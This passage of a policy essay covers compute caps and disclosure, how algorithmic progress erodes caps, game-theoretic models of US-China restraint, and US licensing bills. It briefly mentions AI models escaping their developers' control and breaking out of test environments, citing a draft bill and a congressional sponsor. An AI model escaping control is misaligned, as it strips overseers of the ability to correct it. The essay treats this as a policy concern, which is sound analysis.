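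4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, including a small amount of customer use that feeds back into training. Under a cap, that share falls to 20%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal consequences, for instance because companies would have to include the figures in their financial disclosures. They also expect that chief executives who could be held liable for an error would investigate their own companies more thoroughly.

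Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong incentive to misreport. They estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure, though this figure rests on argument and has not been tested in a trial. How much the error matters depends on how strict the cap is. If 6% means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is still far below 66%. Under a 10% cap, which the AI Futures Project has also used as an example, the possible error would be more than half the size of the cap. A looser cap is therefore much easier to enforce, and in the blog version of the proposal (2026), Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap would delay an AI-driven explosion in research by a year.

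In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues with medium confidence that almost any policy short of switching off the chips needs verified disclosure of how companies use their compute. Even a rule that delays a company's own use of a new model, he says, can be enforced only if auditors know about all the company's compute and what it is used for. This seems right for rules about what happens inside a company, though a government could require outside safety tests of a released model without knowing how the company uses every chip.

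Companies have begun to publish figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute and describes its plans to host embedded evaluators from several outside organisations. A domestic regulator could build on this, since it can demand records and punish companies for false ones. Checking a Chinese company from Washington, or an American one from Beijing, would still require something like MIRI's inspectors.

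### How better algorithms erode a cap

The main technical objection to a compute cap is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that today's best models take C0 operations to train, and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, a model of the same ability takes C0/g^t operations. This falls to the level of the cap when

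t = ln(C0/cap) / ln(g)

If C0 = 10^26, the cap is 10^24 and g = 6, then t is about 2.6 years. After that, a company that had obeyed the cap throughout could train a model as capable as today's best.

Scher and colleagues use a value of 3 for g, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) later estimated it at about 6. The table shows how many years a cap of 10^24 would last at those rates and at two slower ones.

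| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | If C0 = 10^26 | If C0 = 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.5 | 11 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.1 | 48 years | 24 years |

Even after that point, the cap would still delay models more capable than today's. Regulators could keep lowering it, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. If 16 H100s are the most a country can safely leave unmonitored today, the safe number falls to one after about two and a half years at g = 3, or a year and a half at g = 6. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

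If efficiency has improved three- to sixfold a year since August 2025, a run at the treaty's threshold of 10^24 operations can now achieve what would have taken between about 4 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations then. That is more than DeepSeek-V3 used, so the safety margin built into the threshold has probably gone. To deal with this problem, the treaty would give its technical body the power to propose new thresholds.

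Recent figures from Anthropic strengthen the objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

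If many frontier models take well under 10^26 operations, the right-hand column of the table may be more accurate, and a cap of 10^24 would last only a year or two at recent rates of progress. The figures also count against raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, a proposal Ansari cites, because the change would exempt most of the Claude models of 2026.

They also weaken the argument that training is easy to see. That argument, as made in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, depends on cutting-edge training continuing to need more than 100,000 chips. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, about 12,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is close to the size of the smallest data centre they think intelligence services can probably find, and newer chips would reduce the number further. But this comparison leaves out the many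 experiments before a final training run, which also need chips.

That omission matters because Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If so, limiting the compute available for experiments would slow the discovery of better algorithms, which limiting the size of training runs does not do directly. Lifland similarly objects to rules that only delay training runs, because researchers would keep improving their software in the meantime and capabilities could jump when the regulator approved a run. A rival might also steal the unused improvements.

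MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research to address this problem. It would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the design of more efficient AI chips, but would permit applications such as medical diagnosis. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett and colleagues rate readiness to track these people as high, but readiness to define and prohibit the dangerous research as only medium.

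Nobody has measured how far such restrictions would reduce g. A ban on publication and funding would probably have a large effect, since most researchers want to obey the law and build on each other's published work. But judging by the table, modest restrictions would achieve little. Halving g from 6 to 3 extends the life of the cap from 2.6 years to 4.2. For the cap to last for decades, as MIRI wants, the restrictions would have to stop nearly all progress. A single discovery could also shorten the cap's life by years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of about 7, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At g = 1.5, another improvement of that size would cut the life of the cap by nearly five years.

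A halt or compute cap would also be harder to check if models can do AI research, because inspectors would have to monitor what existing models are used for as well as keep track of human researchers. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring use to be much harder than detecting training. They wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training, but by September 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI had taken on more of the work of building AI. One partial remedy is to train models to refuse prohibited research. Barnett and colleagues rate this as highly ready, while Scher and Thiergart consider it probably feasible for the models of 2024, given a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones.

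### The closing window

Several of these problems get worse with time. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. He names three likely causes: the spread of AI hardware, further algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. A release is especially hard to reverse. Once thousands of people have copies of a model, a limit on training no longer helps, and governments would have to control how people run it.

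Ansari reaches a similar conclusion based on how long the hardware would take to build. Secure on-chip mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and about four more years to become sufficiently widespread. Governments can require chipmakers to include them only while a few firms dominate the industry. Ansari estimates that this leverage will fade between about 2032 and 2036, as other countries build their own factories and it becomes more practical to train models across distant sites. Work that began in 2026 would finish between roughly 2032 and 2034, which could be just in time or slightly too late. The dates for when the leverage will fade are rough scenarios, so they can't support a precise deadline.

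Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, doubts that there was ever a time when AI compute could be governed. Ansari reports that Mueller considers it just distributed computing, and thinks governing it would take a degree of control over computing in general that is unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and accepts that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade. Mueller's objection is weaker today because frontier developers still depend on specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. It would grow stronger if the compute needed for dangerous models kept falling.

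Inspectors in 2030 could have secure monitoring hardware that nobody has now, if governments or companies pay to develop it. As these tools mature, a cap that leaves data centres running might become easier to check for a few years, before the spread of chips and better algorithms make it harder again. A blunt halt that relies on satellites and on-site inspectors gets harder to check as those same trends continue.

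Barnett concludes that governments should act conservatively, because they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. He recommends measures that would keep restraint possible later with relatively little sacrifice today. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues had already singled out one such measure, international tracking of AI chips, which a government could support before deciding whether it wants a halt. Governments that delay tracking will later have to search for chips they could have recorded when the chips left the factory.

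## Whether rival states and companies would hold back

Inspections can show a government whether its rivals have stopped, but they can't make the rivals want to stop. Predictions about what rivals would do are often based on one of three models from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In each model, two players decide separately whether to hold back or rush ahead with superintelligent AI.

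In a stag hunt, each player does best by holding back if the other holds back, and by rushing if the other rushes. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either could catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to turn up goes after the stag, and one who doubts it settles for a hare. Both players prefer joint restraint, so the main obstacle is that they may not trust each other to hold back.

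In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a race. Even a player who is sure that the other will hold back can gain by rushing, so that confidence doesn't help. The players need some outside mechanism, such as a treaty with penalties, to make rushing the worse choice.

In a deadlock, at least one player prefers the race to joint restraint, so it would refuse even a treaty that was certain to work. The others would have to change its mind about the danger, offer it something else it wants, or pressure it.

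### A stag hunt in numbers

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people are too quick to treat AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the rival does. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the ones that you and your rival would have led.

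Carlsmith doesn't put values on these outcomes, so the values used here are invented. Suppose that a world led by your country is worth 1 to you, a world led by the rival 0.4, a shared order 0.7 and extinction 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. Your average payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
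| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.33 |

This is a stag hunt, since you do better by matching whatever the rival does. You don't know what the rival will do, however. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is best for you when

0.63p + 0.16(1 − p) > 0.50p + 0.33(1 − p)

This works out to p > 0.17/0.30, or about 57%. Two governments could both want joint restraint and still race if each thought the other only 50% likely to hold back.

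The requirement is stricter with more rivals. If you face three rivals, and any one of them can spoil the result by rushing, the chance that all three hold back must exceed 57%. If they decide independently, each must be about 83% likely to hold back.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had made a similar argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), also with made-up payoffs. In her game, building AI costs one unit, and if either player builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose ten. If that loss doesn't happen, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If the other player holds back, building yields −1 on average and holding back yields 0. If the other player builds, building yields −6 on average and holding back yields −10.

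Grace's game is a stag hunt too, but a player has reason to hold back only if p, the chance that the other player also holds back, exceeds 80%. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 45%. If that chance is above 90%, neither player has a reason to build, whatever the other does. Restraint may still be unlikely in a stag hunt, because the players may need a great deal of confidence in each other.

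### How much safety does time buy?

The 10% in Carlsmith's example is the risk that remains after both countries hold back. The next table changes only that figure.

| Extinction risk if both hold back | Your payoff if both hold back | Game | Holding back is best if the rival's chance of holding exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.69 | Stag hunt | 47% |
| 10% | 0.63 | Stag hunt | 57% |
| 20% | 0.56 | Stag hunt | 74% |
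| 40% | 0.42 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never best |
| 55% | 0.32 | Deadlock | Never best |

At 40%, both countries still prefer joint restraint to a race, which is worth 0.33. But each would do even better, getting 0.50, by rushing while the other holds back. A penalty of more than 0.08 for cheating would remove that incentive and make the game a stag hunt again. At 55%, holding back makes the world hardly any safer, and each country would rather race.

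Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe reaches a similar result for a different reason. If the risk is 5% whatever anyone does, joint restraint and a race are both worth 0.665, and rushing alone is worth 0.95. Joint restraint is then no better than a race, so even a small loss from delay produces a deadlock.

Delay may well do harm. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that safe superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives, so some people would die waiting for it. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks each added year could easily achieve such a reduction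 for at least several years, though perhaps not for decades.

People who seem to disagree about whether a pause is feasible may therefore disagree about how much safer the extra time would make AI. The length of the pause matters for the same reason. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, a two-year pause might leave 40% of the risk in Carlsmith's example and a much longer one only 10%, so the incentives could make the longer pause easier to sustain. Amodei expects large gains from a year or two, which should make a short joint pause look more like a stag hunt to him. He still thinks China would probably refuse one, so either he doubts that China sees the danger as he does or something else in the game matters more.

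One possible source of disagreement is how bad it would be for the rival to win. If a world led by the rival is worth nothing to you and a shared order is worth 0.5, joint restraint is worth 0.45, while rushing alone is still worth 0.50. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which you do better by rushing even if the rival holds back, although the extinction risks haven't changed. If a world led by the rival is worth 0.9 and a shared order 0.95, you need only a 16% chance that the rival will hold back for it to make sense to do the same. Amodei has written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, and people who share that view need more reassurance before they stop.

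Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which a race between two countries is more dangerous than a single country rushing, because either country's safety measures could fail. If the risk in a race were 80%, racing would be worth 0.14 to a country, and holding back while the other rushed would be worth 0.16. Each country would then do best to hold back, whatever the other did.

All of this assumes that both players calculate correctly and agree about the danger. Carlsmith warns that real players may not. A government that doesn't believe in the risk may rush whatever its rival does, and may see no reason to sign a treaty. A more worried government can't change that just by promising to hold back.

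### Grace's case that coordination may be easy

In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Grace asks what makes a pause so difficult. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, are racing to build AI that they describe as a huge danger. Grace doubts that a pause would fail if all four decided they wanted one. She accepts that they would also need China's leader, but asks whether he would refuse to talk, or whether they have nothing he wants.

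The 2026 post consists mostly of such questions. Her 2022 essay contains more of the argument and lists valuable technologies that societies have held back for safety or ethical reasons. For example, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also largely avoided cloning or genetically modifying people, without any explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

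Grace argues that coordination often works without a treaty. People may avoid an action because each can see that it is harmful, or because others would disapprove, and governments with similar interests may pass similar laws. She also points out that if China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

Her examples are good evidence that commercial value alone doesn't make a technology inevitable, but weaker evidence that rivals competing for power would hold back. A country that bans cloning gives its rivals no obvious military advantage, whereas the US and Chinese governments both regard AI as a source of national strength. Grace does note that genetic engineering could make a country more competitive, but the benefits would take a generation to arrive.

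Events since April have partly supported her, because all of her four executives except Hassabis have now publicly favoured a slowdown. Each may still want assurance about all the others, and the 83% figure shows how demanding that can be. But a government can bind all the companies in its country at once, while rival states have no such authority over them. For this reason, Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international agreements.

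Talk of arms races can obscure how much assurance between rivals matters. In *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (Collins, 2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, compares the present to the start of the atomic arms race, then adds that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. That condition describes a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a side that expects the other to slow down has reason to speed up.

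### What the American lead changes

A country that is far enough ahead in AI can slow down alone, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." How much the United States could slow down this way depends on the size of its lead, which people measure in different ways.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that American AI research is only a few months ahead of China's but that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but this might make its research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal levels of AI capability, because researchers can't divide their work perfectly among more chips.

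Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, concludes that the United States can pace its research without losing its advantage over China, as long as it keeps deploying AI. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China puts half its compute into research and the United States matches that amount, China has 0.5 units left for running AI in its economy and armed forces, and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Pacing might not slow research overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

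The argument depends on the United States keeping its lead. That lead could shrink if China pooled its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed. Parrack also warns that the lead in research is largely an illusion if China can steal American models or copy their methods, and recommends using the time to improve security. A rival that found a better algorithm first could also reduce the advantage of having nine times the compute.

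The earlier values can show why a lead makes pacing easier. Suppose that the United States would finish first 90% of the time if both countries rushed. Rushing would then be worth about 0.47 to the United States. Suppose also that pacing would lower its chance of finishing first to 70% but cut the extinction risk from its own AI from 50% to 30%. Pacing would then be worth about 0.54, so the United States should slow down even if China did not. These figures are invented, and a smaller gain in safety or a larger loss of position could reverse the result.

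Grace's 2022 essay includes a model in which even a country without a lead should hold back. Its rival races and does no safety research, but can use half of the country's safety work. If the country puts all its effort into safety, it gives up any chance of finishing first, but it still does better than by racing because the rival's AI becomes so much safer. Grace doesn't think the model is very good, and a secretive or hostile rival might use far less than half of the research. But the model does show that expecting a rival to race doesn't settle what a country should do.

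A country that expects to win, however, has less reason to join a complete halt, because it gives up more by stopping. With the original values, if the United States has a 90% chance of winning a race, it should halt only if China's chance of halting exceeds 70%. China, with a 10% chance of winning, would need only a 21% chance that the United States will halt. The country behind should therefore find a halt more attractive, provided that it expects a fair share of the world that follows. If China thought a halt would freeze it in second place and valued that result below about 0.56, it would be tempted to cheat.

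### What China rejected in September

In his September essay, Amodei urged the US government to try to reach an agreement with China, but also to stop selling it powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. To Beijing, the plan looked like a proposal for the United States to slow China down far more than itself.

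Chinese officials and state media responded to that part of the plan, including the Global Times in its "Cold War playbook" editorial. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the plan's supporters of fearmongering and "malicious competition". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), also in the Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both aim to contain China. They also called for more coordination between the major economies.

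This reaction tells us little about whether China would accept equal restraint, because nobody had offered it. Even a country in a stag hunt would reject a deal that required it to hold back more than its rival. The reaction shows that distrust is high, and in a stag hunt distrust can be enough to cause a race. A government that never intended to slow down may also use distrust as an excuse.

Some individual researchers share this distrust. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his programming within a year. Liu wrote that other companies would build such models even if he stopped, and that "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He worried about his career and about a few companies controlling AI, rather than about extinction, and he especially did not want Anthropic to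 control the most advanced systems. As in the stag hunt, he races because he expects everyone else to, but his fear of an American victory makes restraint harder.

The United States could try to reduce that fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how it might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In Carlsmith's example, a believable promise would lead China to value a world led by the United States more highly, and so give it less reason to rush.

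Patell and Guest give two reasons why such promises are hard to believe. Powerful AI could make breaking a promise so rewarding that today's penalties would seem trivial. Leaders can also change their minds or be replaced. They conclude that credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but more feasible if rivals are unsure whether such power is possible and whether the United States would abuse it.

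They also discuss costly signals, actions that a country would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. The United States would send such a signal by pausing first, as Lifland proposes. How convincing the signal was would depend on how much the United States gave up, and Parrack's argument implies that it would give up little in a modest slowdown. China might reasonably see such a slowdown as a way to use up some of a comfortable lead. A halt that let China catch up would be much more convincing but also much less appealing to American leaders.

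### The hotline and the Shenzhen talks

On 20 September, while the argument over Amodei's essay continued, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a smaller measure to Chinese officials in Manhattan, an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips.

The Washington summit later that week ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). But on 25 September the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence". The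 Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about AI that exceeds human abilities.

The agenda remained modest. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

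None of these measures requires either country to slow down. Even countries in a deadlock would want to avoid a war started by a malfunctioning AI, so the hotline is compatible with all three models. Bessent treated the military agreement as separate from the race, and in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

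The agreements are evidence against the most pessimistic view, that the two governments can't agree on anything about AI. The governments went from the American proposal to a joint announcement of the hotline in less than a week. A working hotline could also give each side more information about the other's intentions. But a government that put the chance of Chinese restraint at 10% before the summit had little reason to raise that estimate to 57% afterwards.

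### The claim that Washington is in deadlock

Some people who would welcome a global pause think it is infeasible because the US government is deadlocked, a problem that better inspections and more trust would not resolve.

Trump's statements give this view some support, though he has offered two different reasons for refusing to slow down. In September he argued that a slowdown would let China catch up, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly warned that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium. Both men were objecting to slowing down alone, and people could make that objection in any of the three games. Telling the games apart would require knowing whether Trump and Johnson would accept a halt if China verifiably stopped too.

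Trump's second reason comes closer to an answer. At the Shenzhen summit he promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026). Global rules would presumably bind China too, so someone who rejects them isn't worried only about falling behind. If Trump thinks the danger is small, he is like the player who sees a 5% risk whatever anyone does, for whom restraint has drawbacks but no benefit.

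The evidence that rival states won't hold back is not conclusive. Trump also conceded that AI has "some bad elements" and that people have to be careful with it, and he may object to international bodies more than to a deal with Xi. He might also agree to restraint in exchange for something else he values. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks easier deals on farm goods could build trust between the two governments. A deadlock based on a belief about risk can also end when that belief changes. Carlsmith expects that political will could shift dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

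China's position is harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi used the same meeting to urge the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. One would expect roughly this from the weaker player in a stag hunt, but also from a country that wanted to look responsible while it caught up, since endorsing safety commits a country to much less than accepting a halt would.

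Amodei puts the chance that China would join a global pause at "very low", but in November 2026 President Trump was the one who refused more openly. If China offered an equal and verifiable halt, Trump could no longer object that the United States would be stopping alone. The offer would also show whether Xi cares enough about safety to give something up for it.

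## Whether a national government would adopt licensing or limits

A government can bind all of its own AI companies without foreign consent, so Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is more hopeful about domestic rules than about treaties. The AI Futures Project would also start with domestic rules. It adds that slowing frontier AI development in the United States would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. But legislators have to pass the rules, a president has to sign them, and they have to survive in court.

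### What a licence needs in law

A regulator can refuse a licence only if a statute gives it that power, and American courts have become stricter about this. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. An agency that read an old statute broadly to block a model worth billions of dollars would have to defend that reading under both rulings.

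Congress would also have to choose an agency. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, but it has no authority to regulate. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, recommends leaving licensing to other officials and paying CAISI to develop testing methods that everyone can use.

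Staffing could matter as much as legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI must test every frontier model before release but cannot block any, and a developer may release its model if CAISI misses a deadline. The requirement therefore constrains companies only to the extent that CAISI can test their models on time. The institute notes that with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, agrees that the government must do the first round of testing because no independent private market for it exists yet.

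The tests must be good enough to justify a refusal, which is probably the hardest requirement. In the long run, the AI Futures Project would like regulators to set a maximum level of risk, for example less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, or about 11% per year. No existing test can reliably tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, so two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The group admits that this subjectivity makes the scheme more vulnerable than its other options to a malicious or incompetent government.

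Legislators could instead define the harms that justify a refusal, as Anthropic did in a draft bill it circulated in Congress in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A court can apply a definition like this, but officials would have to show that the harm was imminent, and by then it might be too late to prevent.

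Companies also need a fair way to contest a refusal, or the courts may strike it down. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes how the bill's July version would let a company contest an emergency order. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. A commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a post about an earlier licensing proposal, doubted that judges should decide such appeals on their merits. The commenter preferred that experts decide the technical question and judges check that the process was fair.

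The burden of proof may matter more than any of these details. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, so a medicine stays off the market while its safety is in doubt. If the government has to show that an AI model is dangerous before blocking it, the developer can release the model while that question is unsettled. Because the science of AI risk is immature, the question will often be unsettled, and a power to block models could be much weaker than a licensing system that uses the same tests.

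### What a president can do without Congress

The legal research organisation LawAI wrote the memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* while the 2023 executive order on AI was still in force. LawAI asked whether the executive branch could, without new legislation from Congress, track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. Its short answer was "no", though it found several laws that could provide part of that authority.

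The most promising was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In theory, the Commerce Department could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or order the others to prioritize different work over frontier models. LawAI thought this unlikely, because recent administrations had hesitated to use these powers fully. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, officials reordered companies' work to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to hold production back. Congress must also renew the act periodically, and the renewal in force when LawAI wrote ran only to September 2025.

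A lesser-known section of the act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI suggested that companies could use such an agreement to pause, or to limit how fast training runs grow. The defence might remove the legal obstacle to coordination that Amodei described in September, but an agreement would bind only the companies that chose to join.

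Another option is export controls, which require a licence to send listed items abroad. The regulations even count showing software to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. But they generally don't cover software that anyone can download, so they can't stop a company from publishing a model.

The Commerce Department tested the limits of these powers in 2026 by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Fable model because of a security vulnerability. In a later commentary, LawAI objected that officials had improvised with legally doubtful powers designed for other purposes and had given the company no due process. It took no position on whether the decision was wise, but urged Congress to pass a proper statute as soon as possible.

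The administration has nevertheless done much without one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say that the administration's current approach is, in effect, to require approval before release.

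The United States may therefore already have an informal kind of licensing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that licensing is politically impossible there. But an arrangement without a statute lasts only as long as the president wants it and companies choose not to sue. The 2023 order, for example, ended with the administration that issued it. Karpf similarly argues that supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them, and he expects evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron.

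### The three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table shows how they differ, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
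| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | None in advance, but the government can block a model | Government approval | Government safety standards, and the government can block a model |
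| Direct limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

Only the MONITOR Act sets out a full licensing system. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to a cap, because it would let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Compute is one of those inputs, so the draft could provide a legal basis for the AI Futures Project's cap on research compute. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

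The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm of agents could appear within 6 to 12 months.

The sponsors emphasise different benefits. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complains that AI companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three, talks instead about clear rules for companies and leaving Utah free to set its own safeguards. A bill that attracts more Republicans will probably need both arguments.

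None of the proposals has come close to a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three AI bills in the Senate and gave no timetable for voting on any of them. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it hasn't passed. Democrats will then control both houses. President Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, including many Republicans. He promised at Shenzhen to block "globalist regulation", but that doesn't settle how he would treat a domestic licence that resembles what his own officials already do.

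The main thing lawmakers have offered AI companies in exchange for federal regulation is an override of state laws. The companies would rather follow one national rule than fifty state ones, while safety groups fear that a weak federal law would override stronger state laws. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In June, Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators tried another version that paired a federal power to block models with an override of state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

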